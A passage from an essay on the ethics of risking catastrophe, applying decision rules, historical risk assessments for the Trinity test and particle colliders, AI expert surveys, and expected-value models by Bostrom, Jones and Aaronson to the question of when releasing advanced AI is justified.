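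Let f(a, v) be how seriously option a violates moral requirements from the future viewpoint v. If no option is acceptable from every viewpoint, the decision-maker chooses the option whose largest value of f(a, v) across all viewpoints is smallest. This resembles maximin, but f measures how wrong the choice was rather than how bad the outcome is, and it accounts for what the decision-maker knew about the probabilities.

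The method differs from avoiding regret because it judges a decision only by the information available when it was made. Hansson describes a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. No fire occurs before the building goes out of use. The owner can still defend the purchase by pointing to possible futures in which the alarm would have saved lives. If there is a fire, the owner may regret not buying a much more expensive sprinkler system but still correctly judge that it cost too much given how unlikely a fire was.

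Hansson argues that imagining the future makes moral thinking more serious and concrete, and draws attention to who endangered whom and who benefited. This is his answer to the possible objection that the exercise adds nothing because the values and information stay the same. He recommends a short version to risk managers: "make a decision that you can defend also if an accident happens." This is more demanding than explicability, because the decision-maker must find the choice acceptable from the hardest standpoint, not merely be able to give reasons for it.

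In the standard case, release is hardest to defend in the future where it kills everyone, and waiting is hardest to defend to the families of the 200,000. After a catastrophe, a defender of release could say that the chance was only 1 in 100,000 and that waiting would certainly have led to 200,000 deaths. Someone who maximises the expected number of lives saved would accept this defence, but someone who thinks the public had a right to refuse would not. The method makes their disagreement clearer but does not settle it, which is consistent with Hansson's description of it as a framework for argument and not a complete moral theory.

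In Van de Poel's adaptation, the decision-maker judges each future by several moral theories and tries to avoid futures that are unacceptable under at least one credible theory. In the standard case, each option leads to a future that is unacceptable under some credible theory. The developer must then decide which future is less unacceptable, and so has to compare the theories after all.

Two features of the method give a reckless developer too much freedom. The method uses the decision-maker's present values, so a fanatic who welcomes extinction would find release easy to defend in every future. Hansson also holds that uncertainty generally widens the range of permissible choices. For example, a man who doesn't know which of two plays his wife would prefer may buy tickets for the one he prefers. That is reasonable for theatre tickets, but a developer shouldn't gain more permissible choices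 by failing to investigate how dangerous its system is.

The method also draws on experience of real inquiries, and none could follow extinction. Risk managers can imagine an inquiry after an accident because such inquiries take place, and the prospect of facing one gives them a reason to be careful. For futures in which the decision-maker is gone, Hansson proposes imagining an evaluator with the same moral standards. A developer can do this, but it also knows that it would never have to answer to anyone after extinction, the outcome in which its decision would be hardest to defend.

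## When the probability is not known

Most of the rules so far have relied on the developer knowing that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. For familiar dangers, such figures come from counting. An insurer, for example, can divide last year's house fires by the number of houses. For an event that has never happened, such as human extinction, the probability has to come from scientific theory, observations of natural events similar to the risky act, or expert judgement. Physicists relied on theory before the first atomic bomb test and added observations of nature when they reviewed particle colliders, but estimates for AI depend almost entirely on expert judgement.

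### The Trinity test

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding nitrogen react too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the concern. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the journalist Horgan, includes a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe recalled working through the problem and finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

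Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a fuller analysis. A fire can spread only if the burning region produces energy faster than it loses it, so they calculated both rates. Where they were unsure, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, and they concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they could not exclude a more complicated kind of burning. Because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called "further work on the subject highly desirable".

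Häggström cites this caveat as a sign that the people in charge went ahead without knowing the test was safe. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test took place in July 1945 and the report is from August 1946. Bethe said that the question was settled before the test, and that his only worry on the day was that the bomb would fizzle. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. But James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw the flash and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

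The best-known number in the story is also the least reliable. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Compton in the magazine *American Weekly*. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that, in her account, Compton had decided to cancel the test if the chance of global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and said the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so three in a million would mean about 7,000 expected deaths.

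The Konopinski report contains no probability, and Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced one. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 Bethe suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, since he never corrected her. But PeaceVoice's *Trinity Bomb Test* quotes Compton's 1956 memoir, in which he recalled thinking that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than running a chance of ending humanity. That attitude is inconsistent with a threshold of three in a million. The documents show that physicists took the danger seriously enough to calculate energy gains and losses, but they don't show that anyone approved the test by comparing a probability with a limit.

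### The collider reviews

In 1999 some members of the public worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, might destroy the Earth. The main fear was of "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets until they had consumed the planet. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. Both gave theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist, and both looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions somewhat like those in the collider, without destroying it.

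Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to derive upper limits on the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year run. In their revised paper, these limits ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. Dar and colleagues used the rate at which stars explode to derive a main limit of 2 in 100 million, which they called "safe and stringent".

Kent multiplied that limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit from Busza and colleagues allowed 60,000. Kent argued that no government would have authorised the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so a limit that allows 120 expected deaths can't be reassuring by itself. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". The multiplication is an ordinary expected-value calculation, but most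 contractualists would also reject Kent's comparison with 120 certain deaths, because they don't add up many people's small risks.

Other claims in the reviews were plain mistakes. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but at their own limit on the risk, a run that long would be expected to cause one catastrophe. Busza and colleagues first said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected. Kent later guessed that the confusion came from the evidence of the Moon's survival. A high chance of disaster at RHIC would have made that survival almost impossible, but a 1 in 10,000 chance would have left the Moon about a 37 percent chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against risks of that size.

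Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits and that the true risk may well be zero. To judge whether a limit is reassuring enough, he asks whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was exactly that high. He also compares the limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which allowed roughly a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing about five people. An equally strict policy on the risk of killing everyone would require an annual chance far below 1 in 10¹⁵.

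Some officials preferred to compare the collider's risk with that of asteroids, which have perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction each year, and to accept any smaller risk. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. The same reply works against a developer who excuses the risk from AI by citing the risk of nuclear war, unless the AI would make nuclear war less likely.

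### When the safety argument is wrong

The cosmic-ray argument also had a subtler flaw. People can only observe that their planet has survived, however common such disasters are, so Earth's survival does not show that they are rare. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after RHIC had been running for five years on the flawed safety argument. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion a year.

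Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for such flaws. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar,

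P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right. Suppose this is 1 in a billion, and the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. We also need the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose that this is 1 in 1,000 as well, which gives

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

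The result is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 8,000.

The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In 1954, weapons designers at Los Alamos understood the relevant physics but left one lithium reaction out of their model, and the Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about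 0.3 percent, far above the annual risk of 2 in a billion that they were trying to establish.

Even smaller estimates have the same weakness. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The chance that the reasoning behind such a number is wrong must be far larger than the number.

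The weak point of the correction is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument for safety is flawed, because a flawed argument doesn't make the world dangerous. If that chance were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the corrected risk would be only about 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate. They also address the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since any proof that it is harmless could be wrong. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

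The correction can change the decision in the standard case. Suppose the 1 in 100,000 figure comes from a safety argument with a 1 percent chance of being flawed. Expected value then favours release only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is below about 1 in 660. A second, independent argument would help, because both would have to fail. The main study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in this way. The first is that the black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, so similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have done damage. If that is wrong too, the survival of dense stars limits how fast the black holes could grow.

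### Risks that nobody can put a number on

The collider calculations at least had established physics behind them. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that we usually can't quantify even the risk of walking a dog. In her example, the owner of a pit bull called Faustus finds national statistics that suggest about one accident per 730,000 hours of dog walking. But Faustus belongs to a supposedly dangerous breed and lives in a crowded area. He is also good-natured, nearly always on a leash and handled by an experienced owner. The owner might guess that the breed and the crowding multiply the risk by 10 and by 2, and that the other three factors divide it by 2, 2 and 5. These guesses cancel out, but if the breed in fact multiplied the risk by 1,000, the true figure would be a hundred times higher.

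This resembles the reference-class problem, the difficulty of deciding whether to compare Faustus with all dogs, all pit bulls or only leashed pit bulls with experienced owners. Burri says her objection is different because even someone who knew exactly which factors mattered would lack data on most of them, and a careful reasoner would then decline to give a number. If permissibility depended on that number, whether someone may walk a dog would often be indeterminate. She suggests relying more on society's laws and conventions where these are defensible.

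Her argument applies even more strongly to a new AI system, which has no national average to start from. Her remedy is less useful there, because society has had little time to develop conventions for releasing such systems. A developer can't avoid the choice by declining to estimate, because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to working with imprecise and contested probabilities. Burri accepts that an upper limit on the risk can sometimes replace an estimate. For example, the owner of a friendly, leashed Labrador in the countryside can be confident that her risk is below the national average without knowing how far below.

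### Estimates of catastrophe from AI

The largest body of expert judgement on AI risk comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. One question asked how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. In November 2026 Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10 percent.

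Estimates by prominent individuals are harder to compare because each is for a different event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several of them. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligence.

| Source of estimate | Date | Event | Answer |
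|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | Median 5% |
| Researchers at leading AI conferences | 2023 | An "extremely bad" outcome, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks | 38% of them said at least 10% |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Quoted in 2025 | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% |
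| Häggström | August 2025 | Humanity wiped out by AI | Double-digit percentages |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | Same as the first row | Median 10% |

A civilisation-wide catastrophe might not kill everyone, and people could survive permanent disempowerment. The second row assumes a level of AI that might never arrive. Aaronson's 2 percent doesn't belong in the table because it is the risk he would tolerate, not his estimate of it. The language models' agreement adds little evidence, since they have probably learned from the same published surveys. They referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 percent of their explanations.

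None of these figures is the risk of a single release, but a total risk of 5 percent spread evenly over 1,000 releases would give each one about a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. That is five times the figure in the standard case and twice the level above which waiting has the higher expected value.

### Scenarios and underwriters

People can improve on bare guesses by estimating something specific. The US government already asks insurers to do this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from an attack that had never happened, a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium. The exercise specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

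Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a similar process for AI. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, then estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and everyone repeats the process as new scenarios emerge. In the simplest version of the model, the total loss by time t is

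X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The average total loss is the average number of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss per catastrophe.

The main benefit is that somebody has to think of the event before anyone can estimate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the method to restrain excessive pessimism, because a frightening outcome may look less plausible once someone has to explain how it would happen. But underwriters are good at pricing fires because they have seen many fires and lose money when they are wrong, and neither would be true of extinction. The total would also omit every catastrophe nobody had imagined, so it would be safer to treat the total as a minimum.

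### Applying the rules to a range

Suppose the developer in the standard case knows only that the chance of catastrophe is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Release gains 192,000 lives at the low end and loses 7.8 million at the high end |
| Risk-weighted utility with k = 3 | Release below 1 in 120,000, wait above it |
| Maximin | Wait |
| Ignoring risks below 1 in 10,000 | Ignore the catastrophe at the low end, count it at the high end |
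| Counting deaths caused five times | Release below 1 in 200,000, wait above it |
| Rights based on what would be normal | Depends on how the disaster would come about, whatever its probability |
| Ex ante contractualism, anyone might be saved | Release below 1 in 40,000, wait above it |
| Ex ante contractualism, 200,000 known patients | Release throughout |
| Explicability by reasons | Either, if the developer can give its moral reasons |

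Maximisers of expected value can decide by assigning weights to the possible figures and averaging them. The highest figures then largely determine the average. If the developer thinks the chance is either 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000, release has the higher expected value only if the developer is more than 97.6 percent confident in the lower figure, which is more confident than most people are when they say that a danger is "probably" tiny.

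A more cautious method is to judge each option by its worst expected value anywhere in the range. This applies the idea behind maximin to the probabilities, and here it gives the same result as Kent's test. The developer would have to wait, because release would be unacceptable if the chance were known to be 1 in 1,000. The method needs limits on who may widen the range, because if a single alarming guess were enough, the answers to the 2023 survey would rule out every release. If waiting might also lead to catastrophe, the developer would need a range for that danger too.

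The explicability test is too lenient here because a developer that always relied on the bottom of the range could still give sincere moral reasons for its decision. But choosing the low figure when other people bear the consequences of being wrong is partly a moral choice, and the developer should have to defend that choice too.

### The burden of proof

Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they deploy it, so inconclusive evidence would count against deployment. This seems right when the risk falls on third parties who have not consented, because the developer chooses to create the risk and knows most about the system, while the people exposed can neither inspect it nor opt out. People would also still be alive to correct a mistaken delay, though the correction would come too late for the 200,000 who die in the meantime.

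Kent's history of the collider reviews shows why the developer shouldn't also decide what counts as a small risk. The physicists drew reassuring conclusions although no one had agreed on a risk limit beforehand. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh authorisation after Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassurance. He wants society to set acceptable limits in advance and to involve experts with no stake in the project. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he adds that someone must be assigned to look for flaws in the case for safety. Scientists routinely dismiss hypotheses with a 1 percent chance of being true, which is dangerous when the hypothesis is that everyone will die.

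Developers could not meet a demand for certainty, so the burden of proof needs a lower standard. In the standard case, a developer using expected value could meet it by showing that the top of a well-supported range for the probability is below 1 in 40,000, after allowing for flaws in its own argument. The developer could set out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Häggström notes that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 called the model "probably" not yet capable of replicating on its own and said that further research was needed. OpenAI released the model anyway. Saying "probably" without giving an upper limit on the remaining risk would not meet this standard.

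The developer should also have to support its claim that waiting would result in 200,000 deaths. If the true number were 20,000, the break-even chance of catastrophe would fall to 1 in 400,000, and release would be wrong even at the original 1 in 100,000. People who want to stop a release should only have to describe a plausible way it could lead to catastrophe. Without that requirement, anyone could block any project by pointing out that nobody has proved it harmless.

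## Expected-value arguments about advanced AI

Several writers have calculated how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for the sake of advanced AI. Their answers range from about 2 percent to 97 percent, although they all maximise expected value. The simplest calculations have the same form. Let V₀ be the value of the future without the AI and V₁ its value if the launch succeeds, and count extinction as zero. If launching carries a probability x of extinction, it has the higher expected value when (1 − x) × V₁ is greater than V₀, which means

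x < 1 − V₀/V₁

On an expected-value rule, an AI that would double the value of the future is worth a risk of catastrophe of up to 50 percent, and one that would improve it by 2 percent is worth a risk of about 2 percent. People disagree about what to count in the value of the future without the AI (V₀) and with it if catastrophe is avoided (V₁).

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive today and measures value in years of life. Without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, he gives the average person 40 more years. That is roughly global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, which is a little over 30. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who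 faced that risk every year would live for 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. The limit is then

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent

Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough.

The inputs don't need to be accurate for the limit to be high. The 40-year figure is slightly too low, because people who have reached 30 can expect to live past 73, but correcting it barely changes the limit. If success brought 400 years instead of 1,400, the limit would still be 90 percent. The crucial assumption is that superintelligence would stop people ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

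The 97 percent figure also assumes that the only alternative is never to build superintelligence. Suppose instead that waiting one year would remove the danger completely, as in the standard case. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. Even if an immediate launch would save all of them, it would raise life expectancy only if the chance of extinction were below about 0.8 percent.

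### Choosing a date

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. He assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Each year of delay makes extinction less likely, but some people die in the meantime and miss their 1,400 years. These effects balance, and launching becomes the better choice, once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r measures how fast the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19 percent.

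| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The table here gives 31 years where the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give 14.3. The 14.3 seems to be an error, since Bostrom's own formula gives 31. Waits are longest when safety research reduces the risk slowly. If research is fast, the danger is soon gone and there is no reason to wait longer. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

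The weakest part of this model is the death rate. A rate of 1 in 40 implies 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. The actual number is lower because most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. If we use the actual rate of 0.8 percent and assume the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 6 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, that takes about 20 years instead of 9, or somewhat less if we allow for the ageing of people now alive. Bostrom's finding that the best delays are usually short therefore depends a good deal on the simplified death rate.

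### Discounting, quality and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds three complications cumulatively. He first discounts future years of life by 3 percent a year, to represent people who care less about the distant future. He then makes life after launch twice as good as life before it. Finally, he gives extra years less value when someone already has many, by raising the total number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74. The second column below applies his formulas to a choice between launching now and never launching. The other columns start from a risk of 50 percent.

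| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discount rate added | 44% | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years | None |
| Diminishing returns added | 61% | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting has by far the largest effect. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so success multiplies the value of a life by less than two instead of by 35.

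Diminishing returns have a smaller effect because Bostrom's curve is gentle. He remarks that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. The curve rules out that toss, but without discounting, it implies that someone with 40 years left would accept a toss between immediate death and another 102 years. I doubt that most people would. The studies Bostrom relies on asked about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether their results extend to centuries.

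### Priority to the worse off

The best time to launch differs from person to person. If Bostrom's formula is applied to individuals and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year does best with a launch once the risk is down to 48 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch, and so gains from each further year of safety research until their death rate rises with age.

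Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off makes the best launch date earlier, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a gamble and many of them can't wait for better odds. The effect would be reversed if a life were complete at about seventy and further years added little, since young people would then have the most to lose from an early launch. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue later years only when they associate them with illness and loneliness. He adds that many old people value their remaining time highly even under present conditions. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

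### What Bostrom recommends and what he doesn't claim

Bostrom's most detailed models separate the years before developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a possible pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built the system, because researchers can then study it directly. In many scenarios, the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

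One version of the argument adds safety tests. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing extinction fails each test 20 percent of the time, so it usually passes. Such tests can identify terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They still help if the developer is willing to act on bad results, because it can launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures.

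Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and stranger considerations such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He also warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for instance by moving development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or by becoming a permanent ban. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

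### Growth against extinction

Bostrom's benefits consist mainly of extra years of life. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts instead with economic growth. In his first model, a powerful AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs but carries a yearly chance δ of extinction. As people get richer, they also have more to lose. Jones measures this by v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, he puts the first at about $250,000 and the second at about $40,000, so v is about 6. With g for the growth rate, running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

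δ × v < g

If δ is 1 percent, the cost starts at 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. People should therefore run the AI until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, extra consumption soon adds much less to well-being, which has an upper limit.

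With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer and run a 4 percent risk of extinction. If δ, the yearly risk, is 2 percent instead of 1, the cost starts at 12 percent of consumption and they should switch the AI off at once, whatever the value of γ. Jones says he made up both values of δ. Nobody can currently tell a yearly risk of 1 percent from one of 2 percent, but with γ at 1 that difference determines whether people should use the AI for 40 years or not at all.

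His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at launch. It also allows for unlimited wealth, and for medical advances that cut the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

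When well-being has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because people in rich countries are already fairly close to the ceiling. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because they are the same kind of good that extinction takes away. Most of that increase comes from a lower discount rate. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year plus the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the total from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which by itself justifies a risk of up to 25 percent (1 − 1.5/2).

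This also explains much of the disagreement between Jones and Bostrom about superintelligence. Both can accept that money has sharply diminishing value, but the benefits Jones counts are mostly added wealth, while Bostrom's are mostly added years of life.

Jones points out that his models omit spending on safety, and that delay may be best while research can still lower the risk. His slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025) list a newer paper on how much to spend to reduce the risk. Based on the figures in his earlier paper, that amount could be large. He values a 40-year-old American's life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 percent chance of death would be worth $100,000 to that person, or two and a half years' consumption. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended Jones's model to include safety progress. In August 2025 Houlden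 corrected an error in the code and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

The 2 percent figure that Häggström multiplied over 35 releases comes from a more casual source, Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?* Aaronson defines his "Faust parameter" as the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and says it might be as high as 0.02. The figure reflects how much he values knowledge, and he doesn't derive it from a model.

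Some readers took it as his estimate of the danger. Aaronson then estimated the danger separately and happened to reach about the same figure, a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured proceeding "with extreme caution". In *On being wrong about AI*, he explains half-jokingly that he took the geometric mean of 50 percent, which his more worried friends might consider sane, and 0.1 percent, which everyone else might. That mean is about 2.2 percent. In a later post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that they saw further ahead than he did and that the least he can do is update his views.

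Aaronson's 2 percent limit is high for a rule about other people's lives. A 2 percent risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths among people now alive, most of whom might care less than Aaronson does about the answers to deep questions. But the limit is far stricter than Bostrom's simplest model, in which a 2 percent risk would be worth taking if success gave everyone another ten months of life.

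### The people Bostrom leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to count only people now alive, even though Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade others that the distant future matters. Häggström calls Bostrom's statement about leaving future generations for later work "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom argue for speed without having to defend the conclusion. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, since misaligned AI might destroy everything before the later work appears.

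Bostrom defends considering only existing people on the grounds that the full problem is too complex for a single paper, so it makes sense to examine one moral perspective at a time. The method is reasonable, and the paper's subtitle does mention "Existing People", but the restriction largely determines the result. Suppose again that waiting a year would remove the danger, and include the 10¹⁶ future people from Bostrom's earlier estimate. Saving 62 million people by launching now would then justify a risk of at most about 1 in 160 million.

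Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. Jones finds that if AI brings wealth but no medical advances, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 percent to 91 percent. He keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and he discounts the future so lightly that this growth dominates the sum. In a simpler example without lasting growth, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population and justifies a risk of 50 percent. These results are hard to accept as advice because they depend on benefits that later generations could presumably also get from a safer AI built a few decades later.

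### Other medicine and unequal gains

Bostrom's simplest model compares superintelligence with a world in which medicine never improves much. His later models include better medicine as a scenario, but he doesn't estimate its probability. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that ordinary research, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, would give people now alive the same 1,400 years. Life expectancy without superintelligence would then be 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,400 = 312 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to 78 percent. If the chance were 50 percent, the highest acceptable risk would be 49 percent.

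Bostrom replies that new treatments need long trials and take time to reach most of the world, so they are unlikely to reduce deaths quickly. He accepts that a foreseeable breakthrough against ageing would change the best launch date. If age-related decline were about to slow by 90 percent, waiting 50 years for safer AI would involve fewer deaths than waiting 10 years does now. When he assumes that the death rate drops to its post-launch level as soon as AGI exists, the best pauses get only moderately longer at a 3 percent discount rate, but much longer at 1.5 percent where the initial risk is high.

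The models also assume that everyone benefits equally. If only 1 percent of people received the treatments, average life expectancy after a launch would be about 54 years, and a 25 percent chance of killing everyone would still be acceptable under the simplest model. The other 99 percent would bear that risk and gain nothing. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others but leaves such questions outside the paper's scope. His argument about the worse off concerns who would gain from an earlier launch, and it assumes that poor people would get the treatments.

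An average can also hide how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction in his model could equally be the expected share of the population killed. A launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each would therefore barely pass the test. Jones likewise treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He adds that many people reject this equivalence and that taking their view seriously could lead to lower limits, presumably because survivors could rebuild.

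### Preferences and consent

Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's model describes what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, but he offers no survey to support this. Bostrom says that people may misunderstand their own interests. Häggström answers that overriding their wishes on that basis would be paternalistic and might kill them all.

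Häggström is less fair when he highlights Bostrom's advice to launch at once despite a 95 percent risk of extinction. In the basic timing model, that advice applies only if safety research achieves nothing, and with a 3 percent discount rate the advice becomes never to launch. But following even the less extreme results would commit billions of people to a gamble, and Häggström's complaint that Bostrom says nothing about their consent is harder to answer.

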